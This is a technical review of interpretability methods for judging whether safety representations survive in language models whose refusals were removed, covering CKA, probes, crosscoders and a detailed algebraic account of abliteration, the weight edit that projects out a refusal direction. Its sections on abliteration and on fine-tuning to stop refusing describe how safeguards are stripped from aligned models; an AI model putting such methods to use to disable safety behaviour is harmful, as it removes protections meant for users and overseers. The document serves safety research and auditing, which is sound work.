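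The same CKA score can also reflect different amounts of change in different model families. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. At depths with such extreme activations, one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance. If one component accounts for 90%, deleting all the others leaves CKA at 0.994 or higher. Kabir and Tiganj compared derivatives of a larger Qwen2.5 model with derivatives of a Llama model. If the larger Qwen model has similarly extreme activations, equal scores wouldn't imply equal change. One remedy is to drop the five highest-variance dimensions from both models before comparing them, as *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) does.

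The choice of inputs matters at least as much. Kabir and Tiganj computed their layer-by-layer CKA on harmful prompts. CKA subtracts the column averages, which removes whatever those prompts have in common, including their average shift along the refusal direction. If a derivative shifted the activations for every harmful prompt by the same vector, to where the harmless ones lie, CKA on harmful prompts would still be exactly 1. Including harmless prompts in the same matrix would solve this, because the difference between the two kinds of prompt would count as variance.

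Centered kernel alignment gives unrelated activations high similarity scores when there are too few inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) examines this bias. For two matrices of independent random numbers with *n* rows and *p* columns, the expected score is roughly *p*/(*n* + *p*), which is 0.91 for 400 prompts and 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions, so the inflation is usually smaller. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected estimator for which a score near zero means no more agreement than chance.

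The correction doesn't supply a baseline, though. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between untrained, randomly initialised ones. For a safety-removed model, a better baseline would be a harmless fine-tune of the same aligned model with a similar amount of training.

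A low CKA score is also hard to interpret. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, reports that moving a single input's activations far enough in one of two identical sets can push the CKA between them almost to zero, without making the classes any harder to separate. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in treating low CKA as definitive evidence of a fundamental change in how inputs relate to one another. The 2023 survey also cites a benchmark of more than 20 similarity measures in which none was consistently best at predicting whether models behave alike.

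*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) edited a robot-control model's weights to suppress one skill, and found CKA of 0.84 to 0.93 between the edited and original models at every depth. The paper takes this as support for the skill being masked rather than erased, but says that high CKA doesn't prove the skill is recoverable. For that, it relies on how the model relearned the skill.

### Frozen and refitted probes

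A probe asks a narrower question than CKA, because it looks for one chosen distinction. A linear probe gives each input a score *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the activation and the researcher fits *w* and *b* to separate two classes. Cao and colleagues measure the separation as

*d*′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

and define retention as the *d*′ of a frozen probe in the fine-tuned model divided by its *d*′ in the aligned model.

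Suppose that in the aligned model, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful requests score 8, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, so *d*′ is 8. Fine-tuning then lowers the harmful average to 4, leaves the harmless average at 0 and raises both standard deviations to 1.3. Now *d*′ = 4/1.3 ≈ 3.08, and retention is 3.08/8 ≈ 0.38.

The scores still rank harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before. The standard measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, it is Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and here it is about 0.985. But a detector with its threshold set at the old midpoint, 4, would now miss half of the harmful requests, because their average score is now 4. Moving the threshold to 2 would cut the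 misses to about 6%, with about 6% of harmless requests flagged by mistake.

The example is close to what Cao and colleagues measured at the template's last token in fine-tuned models with weakened refusals. The gap between the classes fell to a median of 0.53 of its original size, the spread grew by a factor of 1.30, and median retention was 0.38. The old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, but AUROC never fell below 0.981. It would be accurate to report either that harmfulness remains decodable in these models or that the old detector fails on them.

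Retention also doesn't show how well the probe separated the classes originally. At a retention of 0.38, the classes are still easy to rank if the original separation was 8, but the AUROC is only about 0.71 if it was 2.

Refitting a probe helps show whether the frozen version failed because the information is gone or because it has moved. In Cao and colleagues' models, refitting raised median retention at the template's last token from 0.38 to 0.67, so roughly half of the apparent loss was a change in how the information was laid out. A frozen probe with one hidden layer, which can draw curved boundaries, retained 0.51. Neither probe recovered the full separation. A refitted probe can also overstate how much usable information remains, because the model's later layers haven't been refitted and may not be able to use the information in its new form.

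Probes need controls too. Cao and colleagues froze a control probe for whether a request was longer than the median for its class, which is unrelated to harm. At the template's last token, its retention was 0.72 in fine-tunes that kept their refusals and 0.58 in those that weakened them. Training therefore changes the activations at this token in general, which probably explains some of the drop in the harmfulness probe. A probe may also detect something other than harmfulness. The harmfulness probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on the original datasets, but its AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96 on harmful and ordinary requests from other sources, even in the aligned models, so part of its original performance must have come from differences between the datasets.

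Usama and Chang tested separately whether models use the information that probes find. They trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly, then applied them to other models, where they were right 66% of the time. Deleting the part of the activations that the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. They conclude that the information is present but barely used. This is a weak test, though, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so there was little information to delete.

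### Restoring a direction

The parts of a model that change most may not be the parts that control a behaviour. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 124 million to seven billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns and representations had changed. Separately, they estimated which components the task depended on by approximating the effect of replacing a component's output with its output on a corrupted input. The layers that contained the most important components were mostly not the ones that had changed most. Refusal may differ from these tasks, but the result is a reason not to infer causes from the size of a change.

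One can also compute the refusal direction afresh in each derivative and compare its length and angle with the original's. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports both comparisons but notes that they don't establish whether the direction still causes refusals. It therefore also removes each model's own direction and measures how far refusals fall.

Models that have stopped refusing call for the opposite experiment, which is to put the direction back. If *c* is the desired amount of the refusal direction, the repair replaces each activation *x* with

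*x*′ = *x* + (*c* − *r̂*·*x*)*r̂*

and the researcher checks whether refusals return. What a success means depends on where *c* came from. If it is the value that the aligned model has for the same request, then the aligned model is supplying the information about which requests are harmful. Refusals could return even in a derivative that can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so the test shows only that the later layers still respond to *r̂*. If *c* is the same for every request, nothing about the individual request comes from outside, but the model may start refusing harmless ones as well.

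In the toy model's terms, both versions overwrite *b*. To show that the derivative still has a usable *a*, a researcher would have to restore *k* and find that, without further help, the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

Kabir and Tiganj restored the aligned model's refusal direction in models derived from it. This largely repaired the abliterated models, partly repaired the reward-trained ones and did essentially nothing for those trained on compliant answers. They describe their similarity scores and repair tests as partly "oracle-based" and say these measures don't by themselves establish whether safety representations are preserved, destroyed or practically repairable. A failed repair is also inconclusive because several directions can control refusal, so a model that doesn't respond to one of them, restored at one place, might respond to another.

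### Dictionaries for one model and for two

Probes and repairs need someone to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders can turn up changes that nobody specified. An SAE approximates each activation as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*)*d*ⱼ

where each *d*ⱼ is the direction for one feature, *f*ⱼ(*x*) is how active that feature is, and only a few features are active at once. To compare two models, one can run the same dictionary on both and list the features whose activity changed most. This assumes that a dictionary learned from one model still fits the other, and the list can be long. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe an earlier study that had to search about 1,000 features to find the relevant ones.

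A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models. For each input there is a single set of activities *f*ⱼ(*x*), but every feature has two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, used the lengths of these directions to label the features. For a base model and its chat version, the score is

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖*d*ⱼchat‖ − ‖*d*ⱼbase‖) / max(‖*d*ⱼchat‖, ‖*d*ⱼbase‖)]

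A feature scores 0.5 when its directions in the base and chat models have equal length, and 1 when its base direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues count features scoring from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, those above 0.9 as chat-only and those below 0.1 as base-only. Chat training did not necessarily create the features classed as chat-only.

Minder and colleagues found two reasons why that reading can be wrong, both due to the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse. The original penalty adds *f*ⱼ(*x*)(‖*d*ⱼbase‖ + ‖*d*ⱼchat‖) to the training loss for each feature. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero, which they call Complete Shrinkage. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it there, so it ends up in the error.

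In what Minder and colleagues call Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder also reconstructs the concept in the base model, but with different features. This can happen because the penalty is the same either way. One shared feature with activation *f* adds *f*(‖*d*base‖ + ‖*d*chat‖) to the penalty, while a base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same activation add *f*‖*d*base‖ and *f*‖*d*chat‖, which sum to the same amount. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1. Chat training had changed nothing in these cases, but the length test would show one concept deleted and another created.

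To detect both problems, they found the multiple of each supposedly chat-only feature that best fitted the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model. They divided the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Computing the ratio separately on the crosscoder's error and on its reconstruction shows which problem has occurred. In a crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only features failed the test.

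The remedy was BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity that keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and puts no direct penalty on the length of their directions. Most of its chat-only features passed, and they also had more effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ, added some of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Adding the higher-scoring half reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model by 50% over the early tokens of the answer, while adding the lower-scoring half reduced it by 6%. With the original penalty, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half.

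Several of the chat-only features are for refusal, and their triggers are quite specific. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to content based on stereotypes, and is strongly active when a user expresses dislike of French people but completely inactive for a question about building a bomb. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on chat-template tokens, which fits with those tokens being important for refusal.

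This is consistent with the evidence that base models can already refuse to some degree. Minder and colleagues' cut-off for chat-specific features allows a ratio of up to 0.5 on the reconstruction, so a feature can count as chat-specific even if the base model has a weaker version of it. They also say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started responding to different inputs. The same ambiguity would arise in reverse for a safety-removed model, where a refusal feature labelled as missing might still exist but respond to something else.

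The dictionary is also incomplete. Using all of its features closed 78% of the gap in output over the early tokens, but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it did.

### When the change is small

Base and chat models differ in thousands of ways, but the edits that remove refusals are often narrow. Ordinary crosscoders are poor at finding narrow changes because they reconstruct both models' activations with a limited number of active features. A feature that is common in both models reduces the reconstruction error much more than one that is rare, weak and present in only one. As with CKA, a change that matters for behaviour can therefore have very little effect on the quantity being computed.

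Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model, so that a feature in one model's part can't contribute to reconstructing the other. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them belonging to only one model, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. They consider that a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than flagging too many. Because these features are exclusive by construction, their label isn't evidence that the other model lacks the concept. For real models, they therefore checked exclusivity separately, by translating a feature's direction into the other model with a linear map and comparing its effect on the two models' answers.

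Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder, from March 2026, is aimed at narrow fine-tuning. It adds the difference between the two models' activations as a target in its own right. If *a* and *b* here stand for the original and fine-tuned models' activations, the extra term in the loss is

‖(*b* − *a*) − (*W*ft − *W*base)*z*‖²

where the two matrices hold the features' directions in each model and *z* contains only the activities of features not reserved as shared. Shared features make up 20% of the dictionary and can't help to explain the difference. To make the difference larger, the method also has each model answer a set of general prompts and runs both models on both sets of answers.

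The test used ten models that researchers had deliberately given a narrow trait, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word to conceal, or a tendency to give reckless financial advice. A method succeeded on a model if it found a feature whose most strongly activating examples matched the trait, and if adding or subtracting that feature changed the trait. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both counts).

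Kassem and colleagues also checked for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared features scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equally present in both copies. This is an easy test to pass, because identical models have no difference in activations to explain. Comparing two models that differ only by some inconsequential training would have been a harder test.

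None of the ten models had been trained specifically to stop refusing, but the features that changed in the models trained on bad advice included one for refusal. Subtracting it made these models comply with harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Adding it to the original model also caused refusals of harmless prompts, and adding the bad-advice feature made the original model misbehave. So a direction that a crosscoder labels as specific to the fine-tuned model can still affect the original model's later layers.

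### Matching measurements to the four senses of survival

| Measurement | Sense of survival it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Size and singular values of the weight delta | The weights | Whether the change affects behaviour |
| KL divergence between outputs | Causal role, when it scores an intervention | Where in the model the difference arises |
| CKA and RSA | The geometry of the activations | Whether a low-variance signal is still there |
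| Frozen probe | Information that can be read out | Whether the model uses it and, if the probe fails, whether the information has only moved |
| Refitted probe | Information that can be read out | Whether the model's later layers can read it in its new form |
| Restoring a direction | Causal role | Whether the derivative can still supply the signal itself |
| SAEs and crosscoders | Information that can be read out, feature by feature | Whether a feature is gone or responds to different inputs, and what the dictionary failed to reconstruct |

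## What does abliteration change inside a model?

Abliteration applies one formula to a known set of matrices, so some of its effects follow from algebra alone. Other effects depend on what else the model uses the refusal direction for, and finding them requires experiments.

### The edit and its size

Let *d* be the number of entries in the residual stream, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. A matrix *W* that writes into the stream has *d* rows and one column for each of its inputs. Each column is the vector that the matrix adds to the stream per unit of that input. Abliteration replaces *W* with

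*W*′ = (*I* − *r̂r̂*ᵀ)*W*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The refusal direction *r̂* is a unit-length column of *d* numbers, and *r̂*ᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. Multiplying a vector by the *d* × *d* matrix *r̂r̂*ᵀ gives the part of that vector that lies along *r̂*, so the formula subtracts this part from each column of *W*.

For example, let *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8) and let one column of *W* be (5, 0). The column extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 units along *r̂*. The formula subtracts 3*r̂* = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to *r̂*. Both entries changed, although the edit removed only one direction. In a real model, the edit also changes nearly every number in the matrix, so the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how large the edit is.

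Abliteration adds a weight delta, −*r̂*(*r̂*ᵀ*W*), to each matrix *W* it changes. The delta has rank one because each of its columns is a multiple of *r̂*. Arditi and colleagues list the matrices that write into the stream as the token embedding, which supplies the starting vector, and the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks (some older models also have one for token positions). Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, has 65 of these matrices, and abliteration changes all of them along the same *r̂*.

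We calculated earlier that the edit removes 1/4,096 of a matrix's squared norm, assuming that the matrix writes equally strongly in every direction. For any other matrix, removing a randomly chosen direction still removes 1/*d* of the squared norm on average, because the shares along *d* perpendicular directions add up to the whole and a random direction is no more likely to lie near one of them than another.

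Unlike a random direction, the refusal direction *r̂* is a difference between average activations. Activations are sums of what these matrices have written, so *r̂* may well align with directions in which they write strongly. The edit removes a share Σσᵢ²(*r̂*·*u*ᵢ)² / Σσᵢ² of a matrix's squared norm, where σᵢ are the singular values and *u*ᵢ the corresponding output directions. If half of *r̂*'s squared length lay along an output direction that held 1% of the squared norm, the edit would remove at least 0.5%, about 20 times the average for a random direction.

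Reblitz-Richardson (2026), however, found in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that the activations of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, vary less along its refusal direction than along at least 90% of comparable random directions. This doesn't give the share of the weights' norm, because activations also depend on the inputs, but it is a reason not to assume that the share is large.

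### What the algebra guarantees

Whatever input *z* an edited matrix receives, its output has no component along *r̂*:

*r̂*ᵀ*W*′*z* = (*r̂*ᵀ − *r̂*ᵀ*r̂r̂*ᵀ)*Wz* = 0

because *r̂*ᵀ*r̂* = 1. The residual stream starts as an embedding and then only receives updates. If none of these has a component along *r̂*, neither does their sum, at any layer or token. This is why Arditi and colleagues treat the weight edit as equivalent to removing *r̂* from the activations while the model runs.

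The equivalence assumes that the model adds each matrix's output to the stream unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson notes that OLMo-3 first normalises the output of each block. This multiplies every coordinate by its own factor, so a vector that was perpendicular to *r̂* may not be afterwards. In such a model, the formula therefore doesn't guarantee that what a block adds to the stream is perpendicular to *r̂*.

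The matrices that read from the stream keep their weights, and only their input changes. They would still respond to *r̂* if it were in their input, which is why restoring the direction can bring refusals back in abliterated models. For a reading matrix *M* and a stream vector *x*, the direct effect of the edit is to subtract (*r̂*·*x*)*Mr̂* from *M*'s output.

The edited model therefore processes an input exactly as before if the input's activations never had a component along *r̂*. The output for any other input may change, whether or not the aligned model would have refused it. A harmless request can have a moderate component along *r̂* that is too small to cause a refusal, and abliteration removes that component too.

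### Can the model still tell harmful requests apart?

Removing *r̂* from the activations only at the layer and token where the refusal direction was measured makes the average harmful and harmless activations there equal, because they had differed by exactly *r*.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proved that this defeats linear probes. Under any convex loss, including those researchers normally use to fit probes, a linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the class averages differ. The proof that a probe fails when the averages are equal is short. The average of a linear score over a class is the score of that class's average activation, and with a convex loss, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average score. If both classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can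 do better than giving every request that one score. EleutherAI's *diff in means*, a blog post on the same work, states that for two classes, neutralising the difference of means is necessary and sufficient to erase the linearly available information. When the averages are equal, the numerator of the *d*′ measure from the previous section is zero for every linear probe.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out two limits: a non-linear probe may still recover the concept, and a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class averages are equal. Suppose that harmless requests all score 0, while harmful ones score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 the tenth time. Both classes average 0, yet a randomly chosen harmful request outscores a harmless one 90% of the time. A probe fitted in the usual way wouldn't find this score.

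The guarantee also covers only one place in the model. At the last token of the request, the averages differ along the harmfulness direction instead. In Llama 2, this direction is nearly perpendicular to *r̂* (a cosine similarity of about 0.1), so removing *r̂* from a vector along it leaves √(1 − 0.1²), or 99.5%, of the vector's length. The deletion's direct effect should therefore leave harm about as readable there as before.

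In a fully abliterated model, the guarantee doesn't strictly hold even at the original layer and token. The edits to earlier matrices change what arrives there, so the two averages may differ in some new direction. Belrose and colleagues faced this problem when erasing a concept from every layer. Erasing it at one layer changed the activations at all later ones, so they fitted a new erasure at each layer in turn. Abliteration deletes one fixed direction everywhere, so harm may still be readable from other directions at any given point.

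Removing the refusal direction at one layer does not necessarily make a model refuse less. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it from the output of one middle layer of OLMo-3, the model newly refused 33 of 100 harmful requests and newly answered 17, raising its refusal rate from 62% to 78%. Removing random directions at the same layer changed none of its decisions. Later layers could still write along *r̂*, and the full weight edit is meant to prevent this.

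### What survived in tests

Reblitz-Richardson also tested a weight edit to the output matrices of a single layer in three aligned models. New probes for moral content were 100% accurate before and after the edit, and the content still occupied about five dimensions. This is good evidence that the edit didn't erase the models' representation of moral content. It is weaker evidence that nothing was lost, because a probe's margin can shrink a lot before its accuracy falls below 100%. Refitted probes also don't show whether later layers could still use the information. And the edit could not have changed activations on the same text in layers before the edited one.

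The models' behaviour differed more. Reblitz-Richardson gave them 48 scenarios and asked for a moral judgement on each.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Correct moral judgements | Cosine of refusal and judgement directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% | 0.08 |

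Llama's accuracy fell by only seven scenarios, but the drop seems to be specific to the refusal direction. After deletions of the same size along random directions, Llama still got about 74.7% right. Deleting half as much of the refusal direction lowered accuracy by eight points while Llama still refused 90% of harmful requests, so the loss of refusals did not cause the loss of judgement.

The last column of the table gives a reason not to predict side effects from angles. Llama's judgement declined the most, even though its refusal and judgement directions are the closest to perpendicular.

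Reblitz-Richardson explains the difference by what each model's refusals depend on. The test copied activations from one request to a similar one that differed in harmfulness. Copying only the moral part of the activations reproduced 85% of the full effect on refusal in Llama, but 43% at the same depth in OLMo. If Llama refuses based on broad moral content, its refusal direction probably carries some of that content, so deleting the direction would also delete the content it carries. This explanation fits the results, but the models also differ in their training data and in many other ways, and Reblitz-Richardson treats the link as a correlation.

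General abilities mostly survive abliteration. Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, and for all but two models the scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the originals. However, TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, found a larger fall of the same kind. They studied how language models handle the work of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use them to translate and summarise rulings, some of which describe sexual offences in detail. Their version of Llama-3.3-70B, abliterated with an automated tool, scored 7.1 points lower than the original on TruthfulQA, 0.7 lower on general knowledge and 0.2 lower on everyday reasoning,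 but 0.5 higher on following instructions. Three language models graded its translations less than a tenth of a point lower than the original's on a five-point scale.

The fall in TruthfulQA scores doesn't necessarily mean that the models know less. Arditi and colleagues note that the test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss, and that earlier researchers saw the same fall after removing refusals by fine-tuning. Since fine-tuning doesn't delete a fixed direction, at least part of the fall probably comes with the loss of refusals, whatever the method. But the fall was 40% smaller with Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised directions, so another part seems to come from whatever else the difference-of-means direction contains.

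The court study also has some behavioural evidence that the model still recognises sensitive content. Abliteration cut its refusals on the court tasks from 6.8% to zero, but unrequested content warnings, which require the model to detect something disturbing in the text, fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%.

### Stock predictions with nothing to refuse

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for side effects in a task that gives a model no reason to refuse. The model plays the research director of an investment fund. It reads a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate transcript, then predicts whether a company's shares will rise or fall in the coming week. It also gives a confidence score from 0 to 1, chooses a time horizon and writes a sentence describing a weakness in its prediction.

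Fafuła compared the official versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with abliterated versions from a single maker. Each of the four models made every prediction five times for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, from March to July 2026, which makes 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. No model ever refused, not even the official versions. None showed any skill at the task, so Fafuła interprets differences between versions as differences in inclination.

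| Effect of abliteration | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that a stock will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Share of one-week time horizons | almost unchanged | about 95% → about 55% |

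The rise in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła registered this prediction before collecting the data, and the 95% confidence intervals are well above zero (8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma, 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen). The market's rise over the period can't explain the gap, because both versions of each model read the same briefs. The abliterated versions were also more optimistic in the weeks when the market fell.

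Fafuła puts more emphasis on the confidence result, because the same kind of edit moved the two models in opposite directions. The evidence for a reversal is uneven, since Qwen's confidence rose substantially while Gemma's fell by less than one hundredth of the scale, though both confidence intervals exclude zero. The findings about wording are exploratory because Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after the runs. The models also used more concessions, such as "although", but their answers changed between repeated runs about as rarely as before.

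Two technical faults in the study could have been mistaken for effects of abliteration. In a pilot, the two versions of a model had been quantised with different software, and the abliterated one appeared to have stopped expressing doubt. With unquantised weights, the numerical part of this finding reversed for Gemma, and only the change in vocabulary remained. In the main study, Fafuła found that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template, which wrapped the system prompt in programming brackets and replaced its line breaks with codes. Fafuła discarded the whole run and repeated it with the official template, after checking that both versions now received identical tokens. Other comparisons of downloaded models are open to the same mistake if they skip such checks.

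The study includes only one edited model from each family. The confidence intervals reflect variation between weeks, not between edits, so they can't show how much another abliterated Gemma would differ. The maker hasn't fully published the procedure, and the weight changes may not match the formula exactly. Fafuła compared digital fingerprints of the weight files, which show that two files differ but not how. The task was also only in Polish, and the model played only one role.

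### Overlap or damage?

Such side effects have two possible explanations. The refusal direction might carry a more general signal of caution that the model also uses when it judges a moral case or a risky investment. Abliteration would then remove that caution along with the refusals. Alternatively, the deletion might disturb computations unrelated to caution by giving later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

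Fafuła favours the second explanation and calls the effects "collateral damage". One argument is that the task involved no refusals, so abliteration had no suppressed opinions to release. But a model that never refuses may still have a signal along *r̂* that is too weak to trigger refusal. If the edits followed the formula, some component along *r̂* must have been present on the stock prompts, because otherwise the outputs would not have changed.

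Fafuła also argues that a general loss of inhibition should have raised confidence in both models. This argument depends on the very small fall in Gemma's confidence, and it assumes that caution and stated confidence are opposites. A cautious model could be highly confident that a stock will fall. Fafuła rejects the explanation that abliteration simply made the models worse, because they followed instructions about as well as before and most of the shifts went the same way in both families. That consistency is easier to explain by overlap, since there is no reason to expect random disturbance to make both models more optimistic.

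Control experiments also give some support to overlap. When Belrose and colleagues deleted a small random set of directions from every layer of LLaMA models, the models predicted text as well as before, to two decimal places. Deleting the same number of directions that carried parts of speech made their predictions much worse. Similarly, Llama-3.1 lost moral judgement when the refusal direction was removed, but not when random ones were. A network apparently tolerates losing an arbitrary direction, so side effects are more likely to come from what the deleted direction carries. Fafuła's study has no such control, so its stock results don't rule out that any edit of similar size would have made the models more optimistic.

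If harm and caution are correlated, a clean separation may be impossible even in principle. He and colleagues proved this for linear readouts of any two associated yes-or-no labels. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests call for caution, compared with 10% of harmless ones. Suppose also that, after an erasure, a request's average activation depends only on whether it calls for caution, and is *m*₁ if it does and *m*₀ if it doesn't. The harmful and harmless averages then differ by

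(0.9 − 0.1)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Erasing harm completely means making this zero, which forces *m*₁ = *m*₀ and so also erases caution. A linear signal for caution can survive only if harm is still partly readable among requests that call for the same degree of caution. He and colleagues tested this on image models, where erasing one attribute also weakened the signal for an associated one. Abliteration doesn't erase harm completely, so the proof gives a reason to expect some loss of caution but doesn't predict how much.

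Abliteration does damage some models. Reblitz-Richardson couldn't remove refusals cleanly from GPT-OSS-20B with any single direction. One direction, averaged over the model's chain of thought, stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. Even when the text stays fluent, abliteration deletes everything along *r̂*: the difference between harmful and harmless requests, all other variation, and the average value for harmless inputs.

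Measuring *r̂*·*x* on the stock prompts would help decide between the two explanations. If the value is about the same for every company, deleting it shifts the activations by a constant unrelated to any particular stock's prospects, and the rise in optimism looks like damage. If the value is higher when the news about a company is worse, the models were probably using this direction, or one close to it, to represent risk. Fafuła suggests a related test, comparing the refusal direction with a direction for optimism or caution in each model, but leaves it to future work.

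## Do different ways of removing refusal leave the same model behind?

Abliteration deletes a direction that someone chose in advance. Training alters whichever weights make the sample answers more probable or raise the expected reward, so algebra alone can't show what it will change. Kabir and Tiganj ran experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to compare the effects of abliteration, training to imitate harmful answers, and training by reward.

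Both kinds of training used harmful requests from the same source. A separate language model graded the derivatives' answers to other harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The aligned Qwen model averaged 1.04 and 1.60 on the two test sets, while its three derivatives scored between 4.59 and 4.98. The Llama derivatives scored about 4.6 to 5.0. Later differences between the derivatives therefore can't be explained by one method failing to remove refusals.

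Compliance rates matched less closely on a second pool of harmful requests. The three Qwen derivatives complied with 67% to 74% of them. The Llama derivatives complied with 81% after reward training and 78% after abliteration, but only 46% after imitation training. The imitation-trained Llama model is already an outlier here, and several later results depend on it.

### How far the activations moved

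Kabir and Tiganj compared each derivative with its aligned model layer by layer, using CKA and representational similarity analysis. In both families and by both measures, the reward-trained model stayed closest to the aligned model. The imitation-trained models differed most from it, and how closely the abliterated models matched it varied by family.

The rank of the weight change doesn't predict this ordering. The reward training could alter every weight, but it left activations more similar to those of the original models than abliteration did with its rank-one edits.

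The scores are only a rough guide. The comparison used just 128 harmful prompts, so the bias described earlier can inflate CKA enough to hide differences (for Llama, unrelated random activations would average about 0.97). The analysis also pooled each prompt's activations before comparing them. If that means averaging over tokens, a change confined to the template's last token would barely affect the scores. Neither problem obviously favours one method, and the two measures agree, so the order of the scores is more reliable than any single score.

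Kabir and Tiganj found the same difference between the two kinds of training with a narrower measurement. For each derivative, they measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts along the aligned model's refusal direction, as a fraction of that distance in the aligned model. The reward-trained models kept much more of this separation than the imitation-trained ones. The abliterated models kept almost none, as expected from an edit that deletes the direction.

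Kabir and Tiganj also used reward training on more models, giving each one harmful requests from a single category, such as privacy or deception. These models complied with harmful requests across 16 categories, and their activations formed a tight cluster, which Kabir and Tiganj interpret as convergence on a shared unsafe geometry. But all these models started from the same aligned model, and reward training seems to move a model only a little, so they would lie close together even if each had moved in a different direction. Convergence would require them to be more similar to one another than to the original model.

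### Judging a request and answering it

Kabir and Tiganj tested whether the derivatives still recognised harmful requests by asking them to assess requests instead of answering them. Each model rated how far a request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. The ratings came from the probabilities each model assigned to lettered options, so badly formatted answers couldn't distort them.

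The reward-trained models rated harmful requests much as the aligned models did on all three questions. The imitation-trained models' ratings dropped sharply in both families. The abliterated Llama model's ratings stayed near the top of the scale, and the abliterated Qwen model's ratings were in between.

A model's harm ratings may collapse because it no longer recognises harm or because it can no longer use a lettered scale. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten options would average 5.5 whatever it recognised. Asking the same models to rate something unrelated to harm, such as the length of a request, would help to distinguish these causes.

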